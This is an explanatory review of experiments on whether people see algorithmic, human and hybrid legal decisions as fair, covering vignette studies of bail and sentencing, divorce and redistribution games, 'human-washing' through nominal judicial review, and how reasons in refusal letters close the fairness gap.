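Most studies find that people consider human decisions somewhat fairer than algorithmic ones, but people with their own money at stake have sometimes chosen the algorithm.

### John Smith loses his case

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) was the first large study to measure the gap in legal cases. It used vignette experiments, in which people rate short invented cases whose details the researchers vary at random. Each participant read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old who always loses. In the first, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family lives on his wages, but he is refused. In the third, he waves a gun at a bank teller in poor health, who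 dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and gets the maximum sentence.

Three other details varied at random. The first was whether a human or an algorithm decided the case. Participants read that the decision-maker, human or algorithm, did the job very well. The second was whether John had a hearing. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The third was whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so John or anyone else could see how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if the facts had been different. Otherwise, participants read that the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

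In September 2020, 1,710 Americans recruited by a survey firm to resemble the national population each read one of the 24 versions and rated their agreement that the procedure was fair on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for the algorithm were 0.466 points lower on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.305.

The kind of case affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. The regression results imply ratings of about 3.6 for the human arbitrator and 3.2 for the algorithm in the camera dispute, 4.6 and 4.2 for bail, and 5.0 and 4.4 for the manslaughter sentence. People therefore rated an algorithm that sentenced a man to fifteen years as fairer than a human who refused a refund. Chen and colleagues wonder whether the camera dispute scored low because people distrust private arbitration. They had thought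 it plausible that the gap between human and algorithm would be wider at sentencing, which calls for moral judgment, than in the camera dispute. The estimated gap is widest at sentencing, but the differences between cases are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 new participants and only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.578 points, about a tenth of the length of the scale, or a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers are spread). Who decided and whether John had a hearing explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Ratings differed far more among participants who read the same version than the average ratings differed between versions.

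### Can a hearing and a flowchart make up the difference?

In the bail experiment, a hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.287 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.295. The combined gain of 0.582 is nearly equal to the 0.578 points that people took off when an algorithm made the decision. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". They found no significant difference in perceived fairness between an algorithm that gives the defendant a hearing and decides by flowchart and a human judge who does neither.

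However, this compares algorithmic decisions made with a hearing and a flowchart to human decisions made with neither, and both features raised the human judge's ratings too. The averages below are calculated from the regression results, assuming that the two effects add up.

| Who decides on bail | No hearing, not interpretable | Hearing, interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.4 | 5.1 |
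| Algorithm | 3.9 | 4.4 |

An algorithm that offers a hearing and a decision people can follow scores 4.4, the same as a human judge who offers neither. When both offer them, the algorithm scores about 0.7 points lower than the human judge. The gap is 0.5 points when neither does, though the difference between the two gaps may be due to chance. Giving people a hearing and a decision they can follow therefore closes the algorithm's gap only where people now get less than that from a human judge.

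This may describe many minor disputes that officials settle on paper. Chen and colleagues point out that many human proceedings involve no hearing, and that a hearing before a machine might be cheap enough to offer to everyone. This description doesn't fit the Texas bail cases, which did get a hearing. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that people see the two versions as equally fair. With about 630 readers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one or two tenths of a point.

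The experiment counts against the idea that people would find a hearing before a machine pointless. A hearing raised the algorithm's rating by about 0.23 points and the human's by about 0.36, and the difference between those effects may be due to chance. But participants read that the algorithm would use what John said. A bail tool that uses only recorded facts would give the same score with or without a hearing. If people rated that hearing as fair because they thought it could affect the score, they would be mistaken.

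### Why do people rate the algorithm lower?

After rating fairness, participants said whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts and whether it had understood John's perspective. They also estimated how many times out of 100 it would be right, and said whether John would feel he had had a good chance to present his arguments.

Chen and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate belief. If people rated the algorithm as less fair only because they thought it made more mistakes, then someone rating the human and someone rating the algorithm would give the same rating when they expected the same number of mistakes. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap in fairness ratings, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood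 John for 12.0 per cent, and beliefs about voice for 2.0 per cent. Roughly 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained.

The researchers conclude that people's doubts are mostly about the quality of the work, which a machine could improve, and much less about qualities that only humans have. This need not contradict Tyler's interviews, in which voice contributed most to the sense of a fair procedure, because a hearing also raised ratings in the experiment. Voice may have explained little of the gap between the judge and the computer because people thought John could speak about as freely to either.

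There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The method assumes that nothing else shapes both a person's beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness rating. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but admit that the assumption is strong and that they can't verify it. Participants also rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so thinking the procedure unfair might have led them to give a low accuracy figure, rather than the other way round.

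If people rate the algorithm lower mainly because they think it is often wrong, a court could respond by publishing how often it is right. Chen and colleagues expect the gap to shrink, or even reverse, where there is a correct answer to check and algorithms are better at finding it. Whether a lens is smudged can be checked, but bail decisions can be checked only in part, because a court can see whether the people it released returned to court but not whether the people it jailed would have.

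### Does it matter what the case is about?

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked people to put themselves in the case, rather than judge the treatment of a stranger like John Smith. Across two experiments, 1,822 American online workers imagined that their marriage had gone cold and that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Either an experienced judge from the local court or a fully automated system that applied the legislation and case law would handle the case.

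Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge would be, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 9. The human judge scored 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71 in the first experiment, and 6.58 and 5.65 in the second. The difference was much larger when participants rated how likely they were to take the case to court, on a scale from 1 to 11. The human judge averaged 8.39 and the algorithm 5.61 in the first experiment, and 8.30 and 5.36 in the second. Participants were reluctant to take the case to the algorithm even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

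Measured in standard deviations, the trust gap among the divorcing couples was about 50% larger than the fairness gap in John's bail case. This may be partly because the questions differed. It may also be because John's readers were told that the algorithm was highly accurate, while the divorcing couples were told only that it had been in use for some time. If doubts about accuracy cause much of the gap, it should be larger among people who aren't told that the algorithm is accurate.

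The researchers also varied what made the divorce difficult. In the simple version, the couple split everything equally. A technical version added unequal shares of the property, a mortgage and an inheritance, while an emotional version added the partner's mental health problems. Participants found the two harder versions equally complicated. They trusted the algorithm less with the emotional divorce than with the simple one, but no less with the technical one. In the second experiment, they trusted the human judge less with both harder versions. People may therefore be more open to an algorithm when a case is complicated by calculations and rules.

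This effect was real but small. The identity of the judge explained 7 per cent of the variation in trust, and its combination with the type of case explained 1 per cent or less. The type of divorce made no detectable difference to how much the algorithm put people off going to court, and the gap did not differ reliably between John's three cases. The subject of a case therefore seems to matter less than research on moral decisions in general might suggest, since that research has found a particularly strong aversion to algorithms.

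### When people choose the algorithm

Unlike the vignettes, some economics experiments let participants choose who decides, and the decision changes what they take home. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people through the University of Hamburg, nearly all of them students. Participants earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a puzzle). The researchers then paired them up and told them that a third party would redistribute each pair's tokens. Each participant could ask for a human or an algorithm to do this, and if the two disagreed, the choice was made at random.

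The human was an anonymous participant who had no stake in the result and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm copied the answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany to a survey about fair shares. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76 per cent of them would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did so with a probability of 76 per cent.

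Participants asked for the algorithm in about 64 per cent of 1,152 choices. The researchers suspected that people would want it mainly as protection against bias, so they told some participants which of two paintings each person had preferred, a trivial difference that can still make people favour their own group. This information did not affect whether participants chose the algorithm or a human. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to ask for the human.

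When the same participants saw the results, they rated the humans' decisions about a quarter of a point fairer, on a seven-point scale, than comparable decisions by the algorithm. Losing tokens lowered the rating more, by about 0.9 points. Inconsistent decisions lowered it by about 1.4 points, whoever made them. A decision was inconsistent if, for example, it shared out the rewards of effort but left the winnings from a coin toss alone. People tolerated principles they did not share if the decision-maker applied them consistently. The algorithm drew lots separately for each kind of token, so 13 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3 per cent of the humans'.

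Locci and Massoni (2025) studied a setting closer to a courtroom, using a public goods game. Each of four players received 200 points and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Every point contributed earned half a point for each of the four players, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping points. Anyone who contributed less than 200 points had to take a penalty, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth participant, the "external observer", would impose it.

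In one version of the game, the computer and the observer had to apply the same fixed scale of penalties. In another, there were two scales, one of which cost the offender 55 points (about two euros) more. The computer picked one at random, while the observer was free to choose. Rule-breakers preferred the computer when they had broken the rule badly and were unsure how severe the penalty would be.

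That preference seems to reflect self-interest more than a view about justice. A player who has cheated heavily may expect an angry observer to pick the harsher scale, while the computer offers an even chance of the milder one. On the whole, players did not rate the computer's penalties as fairer. They did rate a mild penalty as fairer when it came from an observer who could have imposed the harsher one than when the computer drew it at random.

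A defendant whose worst conduct never reached the official record might well prefer a tool that uses only the record, while one who missed court because of a hospital stay has good reason to want a person who will listen. The people who impose penalties can also find a fixed rule attractive. In the laboratory games in *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2023), players were reluctant to punish one another when reports of what each had done were unreliable, and this drew them towards enforcement by a fixed rule.

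These results conflict less with the vignettes than they seem to, because the human alternatives were different. The imagined divorce would go before an experienced local judge, while the Hamburg students chose between an anonymous stranger and an algorithm that pooled the opinions of several hundred people. Some of the students may have preferred the judgment of many people to that of one, which is also a reason for having juries. Chugunova and Luhan considered whether participants were simply avoiding the risk of one eccentric decision-maker, but found that attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

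People's answers also depend on when they are asked. The Hamburg students chose before they knew the result and rated it afterwards, and the same group that mostly chose the algorithm then found its decisions slightly less fair. A litigant might agree to an algorithm at the start of a case and still resent its decision at the end, so the agreement would not prove that the litigant accepted the decision.

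### Has the gap narrowed?

John Smith's readers gave their answers in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when few of them could have talked with a capable AI system. Since then, many people have used such systems for advice, including legal advice. If the gap comes from doubts about accuracy, it could well have shrunk.

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both consult an AI tool about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge. They rated whether the benefits of using AI to settle the dispute outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28, which is slightly favourable. It was almost the same (3.29) for using AI only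 for legal advice, although a tool that settles a dispute has far more power over the two parties.

In their own words, respondents most often worried that the AI would make mistakes, and then that the process would lack a human element. One wrote that AI "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". The main benefit they saw was saving time, followed by saving money, and relatively few expected decisions to be more neutral. Three years earlier, Yalcin and colleagues similarly found that people saw an algorithmic judge as quick and cheap but harder to trust.

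Other surveys have found stronger opposition. Kieslich and colleagues cite representative surveys in Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered legal uses of AI particularly risky and gave them little approval. In one German survey covering 71 uses of AI, respondents saw deciding legal cases as very risky and of little benefit to society. People may react more strongly to the general idea of an AI deciding cases than to an AI deciding a particular dispute over a flat. The AI's role may also matter. Yalcin and colleagues describe work by Ayelet Sela in which people using online software to resolve disputes thought the procedure was fair when the software acted as a mediator and unfair when it acted as an arbitrator.

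The German survey allows a rough comparison with the American experiments. Respondents rated both AI recommendations and the German legal system for fairness, lack of bias and trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 5. AI averaged 2.92 and the legal system 3.20. This difference is about 7 per cent of the length of the scale, compared with about 10 per cent in the second John Smith experiment and 12 per cent in the divorce experiments. These figures don't show that the gap has narrowed, because the countries differ and the German respondents gave their general opinions of AI and of the courts, while the American participants rated the same case with a different decision-maker. To measure any change, researchers would have to put the old stories to a new sample.

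Yalcin and colleagues suggest that people in countries where courts have a poor reputation may trust algorithmic judges more. The German survey casts some doubt on this, at least within one country. Respondents who thought the German legal system unfair were no more willing to accept the risks of an AI mediator than those who thought it fair. The belief that AI makes fair recommendations did predict acceptance. But Germany's courts are not widely discredited, so the idea still needs testing in countries whose courts are.

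Little of the evidence comes from such places. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28 per cent were about the United States, 10 per cent Germany, 8 per cent China and 6 per cent India. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and only 12 per cent on survey experiments, and courts do not appear among the review's subject headings. The two large vignette studies are American, and the games took place in Germany and apparently France. China has made the use of AI in its courts a national priority, and its judges have systems that recommend similar past cases, so the Chinese public may have more to react to than most. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their results there, because people in China may expect something different of a judge.

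### What an invented defendant cannot show

Unlike Tyler's interviews, vignette experiments randomly assign participants to different versions of a story, so a reliable difference between the ratings must come from the detail that changed. We can therefore be fairly confident that replacing the word "judge" with "algorithm" lowers the fairness rating among American adults reading a short story.

It is much less clear how far this applies to real litigants. Participants who read about John's case lost nothing when the court refused him bail. In the Hamburg experiment, participants could lose a few euros, and losing affected their ratings more than three times as much as whether a human or an algorithm decided. A defendant facing months in jail may care far more about the result than about who or what decided it. But the choice between a human and an algorithm could also matter more in a real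 case. The Dutch courtroom studies suggested that people rely on signs of fairness when trying to make sense of something unfamiliar and worrying, and a decision by an algorithm may be both.

The decision also went against John in every version, so the experiments cannot show whether people would object to an algorithm that released him. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, in which researchers describe their own experiments, suggests that if people already have a firm view of the right answer, their reaction to an AI may show only whether it agrees with them. Some people might accept an algorithm's bail decisions only because they agree with the results, and would stop accepting them if the results changed.

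The stories also present as fact things that would have to be proved in a real court. John's readers were told that the decision-maker predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Actual pretrial tools are much less accurate than that. The readers were not told that 30 of every 100 people like John missed a court date and 70 did not. About a fifth could not correctly recall whether John had had a hearing, though they had just read about it.

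Fairness ratings also don't show how people would act. Chen and colleagues argue that people who see algorithmic judges as less fair may be less inclined to obey the law. This assumes that perceived fairness affects compliance, and critics such as Nagin and Telep doubt that the link is causal. Couples in the divorce experiments said they were less willing to submit their case to an algorithm, but couples usually can't divorce without a court, and their answers don't show how many would stay married to avoid an algorithm.

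In both large vignette studies, the algorithm decided alone. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose this extreme and left out tools that assist a judge, although these are much more common in courts.

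## Does it help if a human judge has the last word?

Courts that use algorithms seldom let them decide alone. Instead, a tool makes a recommendation and a judge makes the order, which researchers call a hybrid procedure. In the bail case, the judge sees the figure of 30 in 100 and then refuses release. The three researchers who invented John Smith have since worked with Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach to test whether giving the judge the final say removes the human–AI fairness gap.

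### A brief look was enough

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Hermstrüwer (2026) describes the design in a talk of the same name. Each participant read about one of three courts, chosen at random. In one, an algorithm decided alone; in another, a judge decided alone; and in the hybrid court, a judge decided after consulting the algorithm's recommendation. The stories with a judge also described the judge's review as either thorough or brief.

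People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the judge. The gap disappeared in the hybrid court, even when the judge's review was minimal. A court could therefore keep its algorithm, add a few minutes of a judge's time to each case, and expect the public to find the procedure about as fair as a fully human one. But the public probably wouldn't have good reason to think so, because a few minutes of review may change very few decisions.

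A smaller experiment had a similar result. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, gave 264 people a legal decision and varied what they were told about its source. Participants rated an AI judge as less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated people, but rated a human working with an AI much like a human alone. The similar ratings for hybrid and human judges are weak evidence, though. If the three groups were equal, each had 88 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues found a gap of only a third of a standard deviation in John Smith's bail case, and this experiment could easily have missed a hybrid penalty of that size.

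### Studies in which the human's effort counted

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that people do notice how much work the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 American online workers about decisions outside the courts: where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant read all three stories with the same kind of decision-maker: an official alone, an algorithm alone, or an official who used an algorithm but had the final say. Some of the assisted officials always did their own full analysis as well. Others did so only sometimes, and participants read that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

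| Decision | Official alone | Algorithm, official always checks | Algorithm, official sometimes checks | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee settlement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People preferred having an official who always checked the model to every other arrangement, including an official working alone. They also expected this combination to be the most accurate, which explains much of the preference. But it saves no labour, because the official still does the whole job every time.

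Overall, people rated occasional human checking about as fair as having no algorithm, and it recovered 0.20 of the 0.25 points by which fairness ratings fell when the algorithm decided alone. In school admissions it recovered only about a third of the gap, and people rated it reliably below an admissions board without an algorithm. In policing there was no gap to close, because people thought a police officer no fairer than the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this may reflect lost trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A human reviewer seems to improve a procedure only if people already trust that kind of human.

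Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans online for *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. The sample had equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants and was balanced by gender. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. In the last version a human judge still made the decision, so it describes a judge who has the last word but does not check the tool's output.

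On a five-point scale of procedural justice, participants gave 3.44 to the judge who used only expertise, 3.35 to the judge who combined expertise with the tool, and 3.21 to the judge who relied on the tool. Ratings of legitimacy followed the same order (3.32, 3.24 and 3.14). These scales mixed questions about the judge in the story with questions about judges in general, which probably made the differences smaller. Participants also described what they had read by choosing from a list of favourable, neutral and unfavourable words. Counting favourable words as plus one and unfavourable words as minus one, the average score was 7.20 for expertise alone, 5.59 for the combination and 1.41 for complete reliance on the tool.

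People do mind when they know a judge has handed the decision over to a tool. If the judge does review the case, the 2026 experiments suggest that it matters little to them whether the review is quick or careful. Studies disagree about judges who take advice from a tool and also think about the case themselves. Fine and colleagues found a small loss in procedural justice, about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the much larger 2026 experiments found none. The wording may explain the difference, since a story that contrasts "AI" with "expertise" could lead readers to see the tool as a substitute for a judge's skill.

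### Which part of the work does the machine do?

A judge can have the last word on a case that a computer has already shaped. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided judging into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an outcome, and carrying out the choice, for example by writing the verdict. In 2021 they surveyed 269 Lithuanians, more than half of whom had been in court in some role. For each stage, respondents chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would produce the fairest verdict in most cases.

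For gathering information, 40 per cent chose the middle level of automation, at which the computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. For the other stages, the most common choice was a low level, at which, for example, the judge and the computer both rank the possible outcomes but the judge's ranking prevails. The average answer was about half a point lower at each later stage than at the first. Legal professionals wanted even less automation in carrying out the decision. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know more about what this stage requires, or may want to protect their income.

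The researchers offer several guesses about why people would trust a machine more with gathering information, including that people use search engines every day and that they may suspect a judge who forms an early opinion will collect only evidence that supports it. The study used a convenience sample, recruited partly through a legal news site and Facebook groups, so the percentages may not describe Lithuanians in general.

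In the bail case, however, the tool goes wrong when gathering information, because it misses the hospital stay. If a computer also assembles the file, even a conscientious judge may never learn that there was anything to ask about. People may be most comfortable automating the stage where errors are hardest for the judge to see.

In *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?*, Glavina designed a conjoint experiment to find how much reliance on AI people will tolerate before they stop trusting a court. Participants judge invented cases that differ in several ways at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each difference matters. Glavina also points out that judges and clerks in Europe already use AI informally, without clear guidelines. Where that happens, a court may not know how much of a decision came from a machine.

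### Why did the judge reassure some people more than others?

In the 2026 experiments, giving a judge the final say closed the whole gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did, according to Hermstrüwer's talk. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) published an earlier account of the project, based on one experiment with more than 4,800 observations. In that experiment, the gap was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White participants.

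One possible explanation for these findings is that many Black participants saw less difference between a judge and a machine. Someone who expects a judge to be biased gains little from hearing that a judge checked the result. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of Black adults said that the courts and the police treat them less fairly than White people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a traffic enforcement experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers.

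Another explanation is that the combination of judge and algorithm itself worries people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research from 2019 in which people who used a risk algorithm for bail decisions were more likely to depart from it against Black defendants and in favor of White ones. If judges do the same, adding a human makes matters worse for Black defendants, and people have good reason to doubt the combined procedure. On this reading, those whom the judge failed to reassure understood the procedure better than those who were satisfied.

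The data from Fine and colleagues complicate both explanations. They interpret their results as a sign that Black participants are more open to AI in court. But Black participants rated judges as more legitimate in general (3.30, compared with 3.21 among White participants and 3.19 among Hispanic participants), and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ reliably between the groups. In the sentencing stories, Black participants gave the judge who used only expertise 3.59 for procedural justice, the highest score any group gave any judge. They gave 3.49 to the judge who relied wholly on the tool and 3.32 to the judge who combined the two. White participants rated the combination (3.37) well above complete reliance (3.21).

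That pattern looks like wariness of the hybrid, not distrust of judges. It also disappeared in the bail stories, where Black participants gave their lowest score (3.09) to the judge who relied wholly on the tool. Each of these averages comes from only about 100 people, so some of the differences are probably noise. Black people who sign up for online surveys may also trust institutions more than those who don't. In the 2023 study of officials, Black participants expected the procedures to be considerably more accurate than other participants did, even when the machine decided alone.

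The political difference is even harder to explain. Republicans in the 2023 study consistently gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, so they may be more inclined to approve of official procedures. Liberals may have heard more about biased algorithms. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

### How human-washing works

Based on their results, Chen and colleagues warn that if people don't care how closely the judge looks, a court can use nominal human review to make a flawed algorithmic process look acceptable. They call this human-washing.

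Suppose a bail tool recommends detention for 100 defendants in each of two courts, and 20 of the recommendations in each court are mistaken because the record lacks some fact, such as a hospital stay. Both courts announce that a judge reviews every recommendation. In the first, the judge questions each defendant for fifteen minutes and might discover 15 of the 20 mistakes. In the second, the judge glances at the score and signs, and might discover one. The second court would then jail 14 more people by mistake, but it is much cheaper to run. If the experiments are a good guide, the public will rate the two courts about equally fair, so a court with a backlog has little reason to pay for careful review.

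Outside an experiment, people can't see how closely the judge looked. They hear that a judge refused release after considering a risk assessment, and they assume the judge did what they think judges do, including reading the file. They may also think that two checks are safer than one. In the 2023 study, people expected an official who only sometimes checked the algorithm to be at least as accurate as an official working alone (5.01 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale). Two checks do catch more errors than one if the second checker has the time and information to disagree, but a judge who nearly always follows the recommendation adds almost no second check.

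A judge's apparent confidence in a tool may also increase the public's trust in it. In the study by Fine and colleagues, people who thought judges trusted AI tools trusted the tools more themselves, and the link was strongest among Black participants. This is a correlation, so people may instead have assumed that judges shared their own opinion.

Participants in the 2026 experiments learned from the story whether the review was thorough or brief, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But each of them read only one version, and with no thorough review to compare it with, a brief one may have sounded like ordinary judicial efficiency. Participants in the 2023 study were told outright that the algorithm usually decided, and there the human's effort did affect the ratings. If a court published how long its judges spend on each case and how often they depart from the tool, the public might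 be less easily satisfied than the 2026 results imply.

A court can engage in human-washing without intending to deceive anyone. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people often cannot do the supervising that such policies expect of them. The policies then give officials and the public a false sense of security, and make it easier to adopt tools that nobody has properly justified. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who approved the result.

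Even diligent review may fail to improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges did especially badly with high-risk defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges was better than they were at preventing the harms the study measured, mainly missed court dates, so when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were on average reacting to something irrelevant. In Harris County, by contrast, the unusual decisions that researchers examined all had an explanation, such as a charge missing from the database. Correcting the tool improves a decision when the judge knows something relevant that the tool doesn't include, such as a hospital stay, but probably not when the judge is reacting to the defendant's posture.

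To tell these cases apart, a court would have to study what happens to the people it judges, but such research is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence from the United Kingdom, found no study of the effects on anyone whose case went through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations it found were based mostly on operators' reports of how much time the systems had saved them. A court that relied on such evaluations could be human-washing without knowing it.

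### Someone to hold to account

The participants who were satisfied with a brief review may have been rating the judge's authority rather than the judge's effort. That would be defensible, since a human with authority is worth having even if they rarely use it.

A judge who refuses release signs the order. An appeal court can overturn it, a disciplinary body can investigate the judge, and in many American states voters can remove the judge from office. The defendant can explain a hospital stay, for example, to someone who can grant release on the spot. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that in all their stories involving a human, the human could reverse every decision the algorithm made. Even if a judge seldom uses that power, the defence lawyer still has somebody to persuade. Some legal systems already restrict fully automated decisions, and one of the main reasons people give for such rules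 is that a person must answer for the decisions.

The 2023 study gives this defence some support. Participants expected the algorithm to be about as accurate as the official but still thought it less fair, so something else must have caused their dislike. The cause may plausibly have been the absence of anyone answerable, although the researchers did not ask about it. In John Smith's bail case, too, beliefs about accuracy accounted for only about 30 per cent of the gap.

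It may be reasonable to prefer a brief review by a judge to none at all, but a thorough review is better, because accountability depends on what the judge had a chance to do. If a judge signs sixty bail orders in a morning, blaming the judge for missing a defendant's hospital stay holds someone responsible who had little control over the result. The officials who bought the tool and chose its cut-off had much more control, but they are not in the courtroom. An appeal court that reads "I have considered the risk assessment" can't tell whether the judge thought about it for ten minutes or ten seconds. A judge's final say helps most when the judge has time to hear the defendant, knows what the tool leaves out, can depart from it without fear of criticism, and writes down why.

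Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the tool. A court that followed this approach would need to find out how often its judges catch cases like the hospital stay before telling defendants that a judge has the last word.

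## Which explanations make a model-based decision seem fairer?

A court can explain a refusal with a stock phrase or with a page about the defendant's own record, and the stock phrase takes much less work to write. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how much the difference matters to readers. They showed invented letters from public authorities to 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education so that the sample resembled the population aged 18 to 69. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

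### Five letters about a daycare place

Each participant read about three people who had applied to an authority and received a letter of refusal. A mother wanted a place for her three-year-old in a bilingual daycare centre near home. An asylum seeker from Afghanistan wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived. A graduate in business psychology had applied for a master's degree in psychology. Half of the participants read letters signed by an official named Meyer. The other half read unsigned letters with a note that a machine had made the decision without human involvement.

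Each participant's letters also contained one of five kinds of reason, assigned at random. After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives the wording of the daycare letter and the average ratings across all three cases.

| Kind of reason | What the mother read | Official | Machine | Gap |
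|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "we are unable to offer you a place in a bilingual daycare center" | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| Empty | The refusal, and that the allocation "is based on the applicable regulations" | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | The refusal, and that places depend on "the capacities of the selected daycare facilities" | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.47 |
| Causal | The refusal and the rule, and that "there is currently no daycare place available" at the centres she chose | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
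| Counterfactual | The refusal and the rule, and that she could have had an offer if she "had considered bilingual daycare facilities further away" | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.21 |

(An appendix to the paper gives the machine's ratings for the causal and counterfactual letters the other way round, which conflicts with the main results and is probably a slip.)

Causal and counterfactual letters both apply the rule to the facts of the person's case. A causal letter names the fact that led to the result, while a counterfactual letter describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. Compared with giving no reason, the causal letter raised the official's fairness rating by 0.82 points and the machine's by 1.22, and the counterfactual letter raised them by 0.74 and 1.10. Because the machine's rating rose more, these individualised reasons removed well over half of the human–AI fairness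 gap. People also rated a machine that gave a causal reason as fairer than an official who only stated the rule.

This result is better for machines than the one in the John Smith experiments, where a flowchart raised the ratings of the human judge and the algorithm by similar amounts. The results differ possibly because readers in those experiments learned only that someone could follow the reasoning, while the German participants read the reason itself.

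The gap shrank more in some cases than in others. For the university applicant, it fell to 0.06 points with a causal reason and 0.08 with a counterfactual one, both negligible. For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18 and 0.22, which could have been due to chance. For the mother, it was still 0.26 and 0.36, too large to put down to chance.

### Why an empty phrase helped

The mother already knew that a public office follows regulations, so the reference to "applicable regulations" gave her no information. It still raised the official's rating by 0.39 points, nearly half as much as a real causal reason did. Similarly, in a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people at a photocopier let a stranger go first about as often for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one, provided the favour was small.

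The German participants were harder to satisfy with an empty phrase when a machine had decided. The phrase raised their ratings only about a quarter as much as the causal reason did, and they rated it below the abstract rule. But it still raised ratings, so an authority can make its decisions seem fairer without giving anyone a better reason to accept them.

Some authorities don't even have to provide the formula, because certain legal systems make exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. Henning and Langenbach cite Germany's Administrative Procedure Act as an example. The exceptions make some practical sense, since offices automate their most routine letters, but this evidence suggests that they remove reasons from the decisions where people miss them most.

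### Causal or counterfactual?

Across the three cases, people rated causal and counterfactual reasons about equally. They preferred the causal reason in the daycare case, perhaps because the counterfactual was that a mother who wanted a centre within walking distance should have asked for one further away. In the asylum seeker's case, people rated the counterfactual slightly higher, though not reliably. The reason given was that he could have moved if his wife or young child, rather than his sister, had been living in Hamburg.

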